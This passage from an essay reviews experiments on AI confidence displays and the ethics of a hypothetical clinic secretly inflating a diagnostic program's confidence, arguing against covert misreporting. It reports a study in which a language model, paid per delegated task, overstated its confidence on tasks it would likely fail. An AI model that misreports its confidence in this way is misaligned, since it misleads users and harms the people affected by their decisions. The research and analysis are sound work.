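Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. Everyone took part in a single session, and the researchers did not test experts or study how people adapt to an AI over time. Because participants got no feedback, they had little chance to discover that the displayed confidence was too high. The researchers acknowledge that the AI "can mislead the user" and describe the methods as "not currently suitable for practical use". They are more optimistic in their conclusion, where they argue that designers could use the approach with an accurate model of human behaviour. Such a model would be hard to keep accurate, since people's behaviour might change once they learned how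 often confident advice was wrong.

### An experiment in which overconfidence did harm

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found nearly the opposite. They asked people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The 42 people in each group answered ten practice questions, completed a survey and then answered 30 more questions without feedback.

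Most people did not recognise the problem. In the survey, 26% of those with the overconfident AI identified it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI identified it as underconfident. Guessing at random among the three options would have been slightly more accurate. Trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

The displayed confidence still affected how often people took the AI's advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 57% of the time if the displayed confidence matched its accuracy, 70% if the confidence was too high and 40% if it was too low.

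Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new people. This time, they told participants before the practice questions whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. The AI was right on 21 of the 30 main questions and wrong on nine, so the paper's percentages can be converted into the average number of times each person switched to its answer.

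| AI's average confidence | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, not disclosed | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.5 points |
| 70%, not disclosed | 5.7 | 2.5 | 11.9 points |
| 80%, not disclosed | 5.6 | 3.7 | 7.2 points |
| 60%, disclosed | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7.0 points |
| 70%, disclosed | 5.7 | 2.6 | 12.5 points |
| 80%, disclosed | 4.1 | 2.8 | 8.0 points |

In the first experiment, people accepted more wrong advice, but no more right advice, when the AI's displayed confidence was too high. When it was too low, they missed about two right answers that they would otherwise have accepted.

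These results probably differ from Vodrahalli and colleagues' mainly because of how much people already knew. On art, the advice was far more accurate than the participants. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people were right 65.1% of the time without help, so the AI was only about five points better. Participants who saw an average confidence of 70% finished at about 77% accuracy, which was better than the AI alone and, if they started near 65%, better than they could do alone. They must often have been able to tell when to keep their own answer, and inflated confidence made people give up some of those answers.

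This fits an earlier finding by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), who showed in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that honestly displaying an AI's confidence could help people judge when to trust it. They added that better decisions by the person and the AI together might also depend on whether the person knew something that could make up for the AI's errors.

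Li and colleagues matched the AI's average confidence to its average accuracy, and let the confidence shown for each question vary by up to 15 points. An AI could meet this condition and still be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, which weakens their evidence for calibration. The experiment shows that the average level of confidence matters, but it does not show how people would respond to a display that was accurate at every level of confidence.

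Disclosure helped people recognise the problem. In the second experiment, 74% correctly identified the overconfident AI and 76% the underconfident one. People with the overconfident AI then rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, so their final accuracy was not significantly better than without disclosure. Their average trust in its predictions was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 for people who had not been told, although the predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Drivers who were told that a self-driving car's display might be false reacted in a similar way.

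The notice's wording may have encouraged people to discount the advice too much. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claimed 90% confidence but was right only 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A more useful notice would have told people to subtract 10 points from the displayed figure. The practice feedback also makes the result harder to interpret, because someone who saw the AI make several mistakes might have trusted it less even without the notice.

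Li and colleagues cite Vodrahalli and colleagues' work as an example of altering the confidence an AI shows with good intentions. They don't take a position on whether to allow this, but they warn that it could lead people into choices that harm them when the stakes are high, and they call for an industry standard.

### When calibrated confidence misleads a sensible person

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved mathematically that a calibrated confidence figure isn't always enough for a good decision. They assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act when either her own confidence or the AI's rises. They show that in some situations, no one who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is generally a good guide.

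The following invented example has the same structure. A program estimates for a doctor that each of 200 patients has a 50% chance of benefiting from a treatment. The doctor is inclined to treat the 100 patients who have a promising scan, but only 30 of them would benefit, compared with 70 of the other 100. The program is calibrated, since 100 of the 200 patients would benefit.

The best policy is to treat only the patients she is doubtful about, which would be right for 140 of the 200. But no sensible doctor would do this, because her confidence is usually informative and the program shows the same figure for every patient. If she follows her own inclination, she is right for only 60. Treating everyone or no one would be right for 100.

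This could happen if the program gave the scan too much weight. A good scan would raise some patients' figures to 50% when they should be lower, and a bad scan would pull others down to 50% when they should be higher. The errors cancel on average, so a calibration test doesn't detect them. The doctor relies on the same scan, so her confidence is highest for the patients whose chances the program overstates.

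Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's solution is human-alignment. It requires that if the person and the AI are each at least as confident about one case as about another, the outcome is at least as likely in the first case. If this always holds, a rational person could follow the best possible policy. If it holds only approximately, she may lose something, but the possible loss is smaller when the violations are smaller.

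Designers can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. The doctor would first enter her view, and the program would then show 30% for the patients she wanted to treat and 70% for those she doubted she should treat.

Multicalibration changes the displayed figure to suit the user, as does Vodrahalli and colleagues' function, which moves the figure away from the best estimate. But multicalibration does not misreport anything, because it uses the doctor's opinion as further evidence to improve the estimate. The doctor should still know that the figure already takes her opinion into account. Otherwise, she might see 30%, average it with her own 80% and treat a patient who probably won't benefit.

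The reanalysis offers some support for the theory. On all four tasks, people judged better with advice than without it, but they outperformed the advice only on the cities task, where alignment was best. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez called for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

### A card game with honest confidence

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people to play an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. The player gave their confidence, saw the AI's confidence that the card was red, and could then change their guess. The game then revealed the card, and the player won or lost a point worth £0.12.

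The researchers made the AI perfectly calibrated and varied its alignment by controlling which cards players saw. In the group with the worst alignment, they made red cards more likely to appear when the pile had fewer reds than the AI's figure implied, and less likely when it had more. Players' own impressions therefore tended to mislead them, as the doctor's did.

Players whose first guess was not the best one for the pile were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess if they were in either of the two better-aligned groups. But these groups had also seen different selections of cards, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to the AI's confidence.

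A fourth group allowed a fairer test because its players saw cards selected in the same way as those in the worst-aligned group, but the researchers used multicalibration to adjust the AI's confidence. This cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, and players ended with the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong when their first guess was already the best one and weak otherwise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suspect that more data and finer adjustments would have a larger effect.

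The two-point gain is modest compared with the 8.5 that Vodrahalli and colleagues found for art in the UK, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and measures were different. The card game's result is still more useful for a designer who wants to help people without deceiving them, because players could check the AI against the cards after every round and its confidence was not misreported.

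*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that, when an AI predicts which of two outcomes will occur, perfect alignment can also make it quicker to learn the best way to combine the AI's confidence with a person's own. Inflating the AI's confidence could make this harder to learn, especially if the amount of inflation varies with the original confidence level.

### Experts and language models

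Vodrahalli and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez all tested members of the public recruited online. The advice in their experiments came from an average of other people's answers, a prepared list and the known contents of a pile of cards, not from a working AI model. The results therefore apply only by analogy to doctors or people using a chatbot.

Altered confidence could easily harm an expert. Suppose that a doctor is right 85% of the time and the advice is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, then by the formula for disagreements, the advice is right in only 41% of them. If a higher displayed confidence made her follow it in 100 more disagreements, she would correct 41 mistakes and make 59 new ones. A function fitted to beginners would make her decisions worse, just as an exaggerated chance of rain harms people who would have decided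 sensibly with the true figure. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not adjust their function for individual users, so a beginner and an expert would see the same inflated confidence.

A different problem with language models is that their original confidence may already be too high. Li and colleagues note that some models give wrong answers with great confidence, and that models can express confidence in words as well as percentages. Neither Li's team nor Vodrahalli's tested phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", which people may interpret in different ways.

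Suppose a model displays 85% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. With α and β both equal to 1, the function would raise the figure to 94%, so a user would see a 6% chance of error when the real chance was 30%. Vodrahalli and colleagues' method assumes that the original confidence is calibrated, and they recommend correcting it first if it isn't. For this model, a developer would have to lower the displayed confidence to 70% before applying the function.

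## Whether the conditions permit misreported AI confidence

Suppose a clinic uses a program to help its doctors read scans. For each scan, the program recommends one of two diagnoses and displays its confidence. On one group of difficult scans, its recommendations are right 60% of the time, and its confidence is also 60%. The doctors often ignore the program, so the clinic's manager has the screen show 80% for these scans without telling them.

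The manager wants more patients to get the right diagnosis, but she is deliberately misreporting the program's confidence.

### The case for showing 80%

Reporting an AI's real confidence may not help a doctor who misreads the number. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) propose a correction based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. According to the theory, people give high probabilities too little weight and low ones too much. If people treat a reported 90% as 80%, then a system whose real estimate is 80% should report 90%.

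The theory's weighting function is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where *p* is the reported probability and *w(p)* is the weight people give it. Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, which earlier research had estimated for Americans. A doctor who fits this pattern gives a reported 60% a weight of about 53%. That is hardly better than a coin toss, and it might explain why she ignores the program.

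The researchers tested the correction on rain forecasts with 150 people, who each saw 20 forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. They also tested it on predictions of whether borrowers would repay loans. In both tests, people's decisions followed the predictions most closely when the researchers had calibrated the program and then applied the correction, though people did not say they trusted it more. Following the predictions more closely doesn't show that people made better decisions, because someone with good reason to disagree with a program, such as a doctor, should sometimes do so.

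The correction doesn't justify displaying 80% anyway. By the same formula, a display of about 70% would be enough to make the doctor treat the advice as 60% likely to be right, and 80% would make her treat it as 68%. The correction would also understate small risks, showing a 5% chance of a tumour as less than 2%. And the weight people give a probability isn't quite the same as what they believe about it, since someone who undervalues a 90% chance of a prize may still know exactly what 90% means.

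Vodrahalli and colleagues offer a looser defence, suggesting that the altered figure be seen as a nudge, because a person who sees 70% may not fully absorb what it means. Their results make it at least plausible that an inflated figure can help the average user decide better. If that were true in the clinic, insisting on the accurate 60% would mean accepting some wrong diagnoses, and the patients who received them could fairly object.

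### The case for showing 60%

A canteen nudges people when it puts fruit at eye level. If it printed a false calorie count on the cake, it would misinform them about what they wanted to know. The program's confidence is more like the calorie count, since the doctor reads it to learn how likely the recommendation is to be right.

She may also combine it with other evidence. Suppose a blood test comes back positive, a result twice as likely if the program's diagnosis is right as if it is wrong, and the test and the program err independently. At 60%, the odds in favour of the diagnosis are 1.5 to 1, and the blood test doubles them to 3 to 1, or 75%. At 80%, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, or 89%. A surgeon who operates only above 85% would wait if given the true figure of 60% and operate if given the false figure of 80%.

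That surgeon may work at another hospital and have found the 80% figure in the patient's notes. The manager chose the figure to offset her own doctors' habit of ignoring advice, a habit the surgeon may not share. The patient may also hear the figure and use it to decide whether to agree to the operation.

An inflated figure could even affect how doctors judge scans without the program. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed a type that can indicate cancer. They practised with a program that was right about 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the program's original figures, which were too cautious for its accuracy, another saw corrected figures, and a third saw only its verdicts. Only the group that saw the cautious figures became better calibrated. Its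 average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. These novices seem to have picked up the program's general caution without learning which cells were hard to judge.

An inaccurate display helped these people, which gives the manager some support. But it helped by understating the program's confidence, and the paper concludes that this "does not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty". It recommends keeping the true probability available and making any adjustment explicit. An inflated display would presumably have the opposite effect. The paper also cites *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), which found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence and stayed there, worsening calibration for the majority who were already overconfident. Doctors who got used to seeing 80% might become surer of their own readings even when the program was down.

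Anthropic rejects the practice for its Claude AI models. Its constitution for Claude, a public document on how the models should behave, rules out even white lies and says that Claude avoids conveying "beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in the others. Businesses that build on Claude are not allowed to have it give users false information that could deceive them, so the manager could not instruct it to say 80%. These rules describe intended behavior and don't show that the models' stated confidence is accurate.

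### Better for some doctors, worse for others

Suppose that the raised figure makes every doctor follow the program on all of the difficult scans, so that each of them is right 60% of the time. A doctor who would be right 50% of the time alone gains ten percentage points, and one who would be right 70% of the time loses ten. If the clinic has equal numbers of each, the average gain is

$$\frac{(60 - 50) + (60 - 70)}{2} = 0$$

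For every 100 scans, the weaker doctor's patients receive ten more correct diagnoses and the stronger doctor's patients receive ten fewer. If a share *s* of the doctors are weaker, the average gain is 20*s* − 10 percentage points, which is positive when weaker doctors are the majority. The display would then look successful in a trial that reported only the average, even though the stronger doctors' patients were worse off.

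The false figure also does the most damage to a doctor who responds to it sensibly. If she knows that she is right 70% of the time, she should follow advice that is 80% reliable and ignore advice that is 60% reliable. If the system reports 80% when the true figure is 60%, she will follow advice she should ignore.

These doctors would do better with honest information about their own accuracy. If the weaker doctor followed the program and the stronger one did not, the weaker would be right 60% of the time and the stronger 70%, an average gain of five points.

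The manager may also be wrong to assume that the doctors should use the program more. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that trusting an AI too little can sometimes protect accuracy. People may overlook how much the AI's information overlaps with their own. If the doctor and the program rely on the same shadow in a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

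### Applying the conditions

The manager easily meets the condition on motive, but she is deceiving doctors to help patients. Isaac and Bridewell's "greater good" can include the benefit to patients. Shim and Arkin require a benefit to the person deceived, and a doctor benefits only if the deception leads her to make fewer mistakes, which it doesn't do for the stronger doctors.

The motive would also look worse if the change had come from a supplier that earned a fee each time a doctor accepted the advice. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) studied a similar incentive by having a language model play an agent that earned a fee whenever a user handed it a task. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that, according to the researchers' instructions, it would probably fail.

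There isn't enough evidence to say whether the clinic's display benefits anyone. Finding out would take a trial that showed doctors either 80% or an honest 60% and reported results separately for stronger and weaker doctors. Until then, Sharkey and Sharkey would presumably not display the 80%.

The display fails the consent condition because nobody has agreed to it. The manager could ask the doctors for consent. Anthropic describes deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood, so by that standard a doctor who agreed would not be deceived. But patients would bear the consequences without having agreed to anything. Asking the doctors would probably also undo the display's effect, since participants in Li and colleagues' study rejected more correct advice after a similar disclosure.

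The display also violates the autonomy of a doctor who has decided to follow only advice that is more reliable than her own judgement, because it makes her break that rule without knowing it.

Whether she could discover this depends on how often she learns the real diagnosis. Suppose she keeps a record of 20 of these scans, and later tests show that the program was right about 12 of them, as its true accuracy would predict. If the 80% figure were accurate, the program would get 12 or fewer right only about 3% of the time, so she would have good reason to be suspicious. Without such records, she might never notice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted to an adviser's quality only if they were shown the right answers. Otherwise, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always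 been right.

However, people can learn to correct for a misleading display. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), they did so when an AI's confidence was too high or too low, and even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. The manager's inflated figure will therefore probably stop working if her doctors regularly find out which diagnoses were right, but without that feedback, nobody in the clinic is likely to notice when the figure does harm.

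The effect on trust is uncertain but probably bad. A doctor who discovers the change may start to doubt the program even when it displays an unaltered 95%, much as drivers doubted an accurate car display after a warning. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that lay users seemed open to a machine lying if the lie was certain to help the team. It also points out that the machine may be mistaken, for example because of a faulty sensor, and that people may judge a lie that goes wrong more harshly than an honest error.

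Finally, the manager made the decision alone. Under the IEEE's guidance, an outside body should certify her reasons, and a careful one would ask for the trial she hasn't run.

Of the accounts that set conditions, only Isaac and Bridewell's seems likely to permit secretly misreporting the AI's confidence as 80%, and only if the benefit to patients is real and large enough. The manager could meet some of the conditions she now fails by telling the doctors that the figure is misreported, but she would then have to find out whether it still had the intended effect.

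### Tax software, speedometers and the rehabilitation robot

The manager might reply that people already accept similar displays. The table compares her display with a staged progress display and two devices that show an incorrect measurement.

| | TurboTax's staged checks | Speedometer | Rehabilitation robot | Clinic's display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it misstates | When the program checks the return, and for how long | The car's speed, within a legal limit | The force a patient exerts | The chance that the advice is right |
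| Who bears most of the cost if it misleads | The customer | The driver, who arrives late | The patient using it | A patient who may never see it |
| Can the user check it? | Only by reading the website's code | Yes, with a phone | Hardly | Only by recording many outcomes |
| Does it work if users know? | Untested | Yes | Yes, at least partly | Doubtful |

The speedometer also shows a number that is too high, but that error suits nearly every driver, whereas raising the program's confidence helps one doctor and harms another. The robot, like the clinic's program, is meant to get people to make more use of something they underuse. A therapist can defend the robot's deception because the patient can agree to it and receives any benefit herself, but the clinic has neither defence.

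Only the comparison to TurboTax's staged checks holds. Both TurboTax's display and the clinic's can make people think the software's work is more reliable than it is, so they stop checking for themselves. The clinic's display is harder to excuse because it gives a specific false figure for reliability, and the consequences of a skipped check fall on someone other than the person who skipped it.

### Getting doctors to use good advice without a false number

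Training is one honest alternative, but *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports that the usual methods often take several sessions, and that a trainer may need 100 or more judgements to measure how far a person's confidence is from their accuracy. The paper's experiment suggests a quicker method, in which doctors would practise on old scans with a display that openly understates the program's confidence. This would address doctors' overconfidence in their own readings, which may be one reason they ignore the program's advice. The researchers told participants that the program was about 94% accurate, but apparently not that its confidence figures were too low, so it is unclear whether the method would work if people knew this.

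Feedback on past accuracy is more promising. Each month, the clinic could privately show every doctor how often she and the program had been right on scans with a confirmed diagnosis. The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggest that people would adjust how much they rely on the program, and that the stronger doctor would learn that she should often keep her own answer. A fair comparison would certainly require more cases than the ten practice questions Li and colleagues used.

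The manager could also put a recommendation beside the true confidence. For example, the screen could show 60% and advise the doctor to follow the program if she would otherwise be guessing. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tests a related policy of showing supporting information only when it should reduce the person's expected error by enough. In two user studies, people and AI together could do better under this policy than when people chose what to see, but the advantage varied between tasks. The paper suggests that people may follow advice less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it, so some doctors might ignore the recommendation.

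Giving reasons may matter more than giving a confidence number. In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched. The clinic's program could similarly outline the part of the scan it relied on so the doctor could look at it herself.

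The clinic should judge any of these changes by the doctors' accuracy, not their confidence. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several styles of advice about 40 claims, including distorted and intentionally misleading ones. People became more confident after every style, even those that did not improve their accuracy.

If the adjustment were published, the program would still show 80%, but doctors would know that the figure stands for an estimate of 60%. As with the biased rain forecasts, doctors can't correct for the adjustment if the program also shows 80% when its estimate is 80%. Arghal and colleagues calculated the loss from a similar problem in their model. The language model's distorted reports destroyed 68% of the gains from delegating tasks to it, and 71% of that loss came from information that no user could recover, however well she understood the model's behaviour. They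 used simulated users and rewarded the AI for being given tasks, so the loss in a clinic could be much smaller. Even a reversible adjustment might achieve little, because doctors could convert the figure back to 60%.

In the longer term, the clinic could ask for a program that is better at the scans the clinic's doctors misread. The model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* suggests that training an AI to supply what a person lacks can raise their joint accuracy even if the AI is no more accurate on its own. The doctors would then have a better reason to follow its advice, and the manager could tell them that reason.
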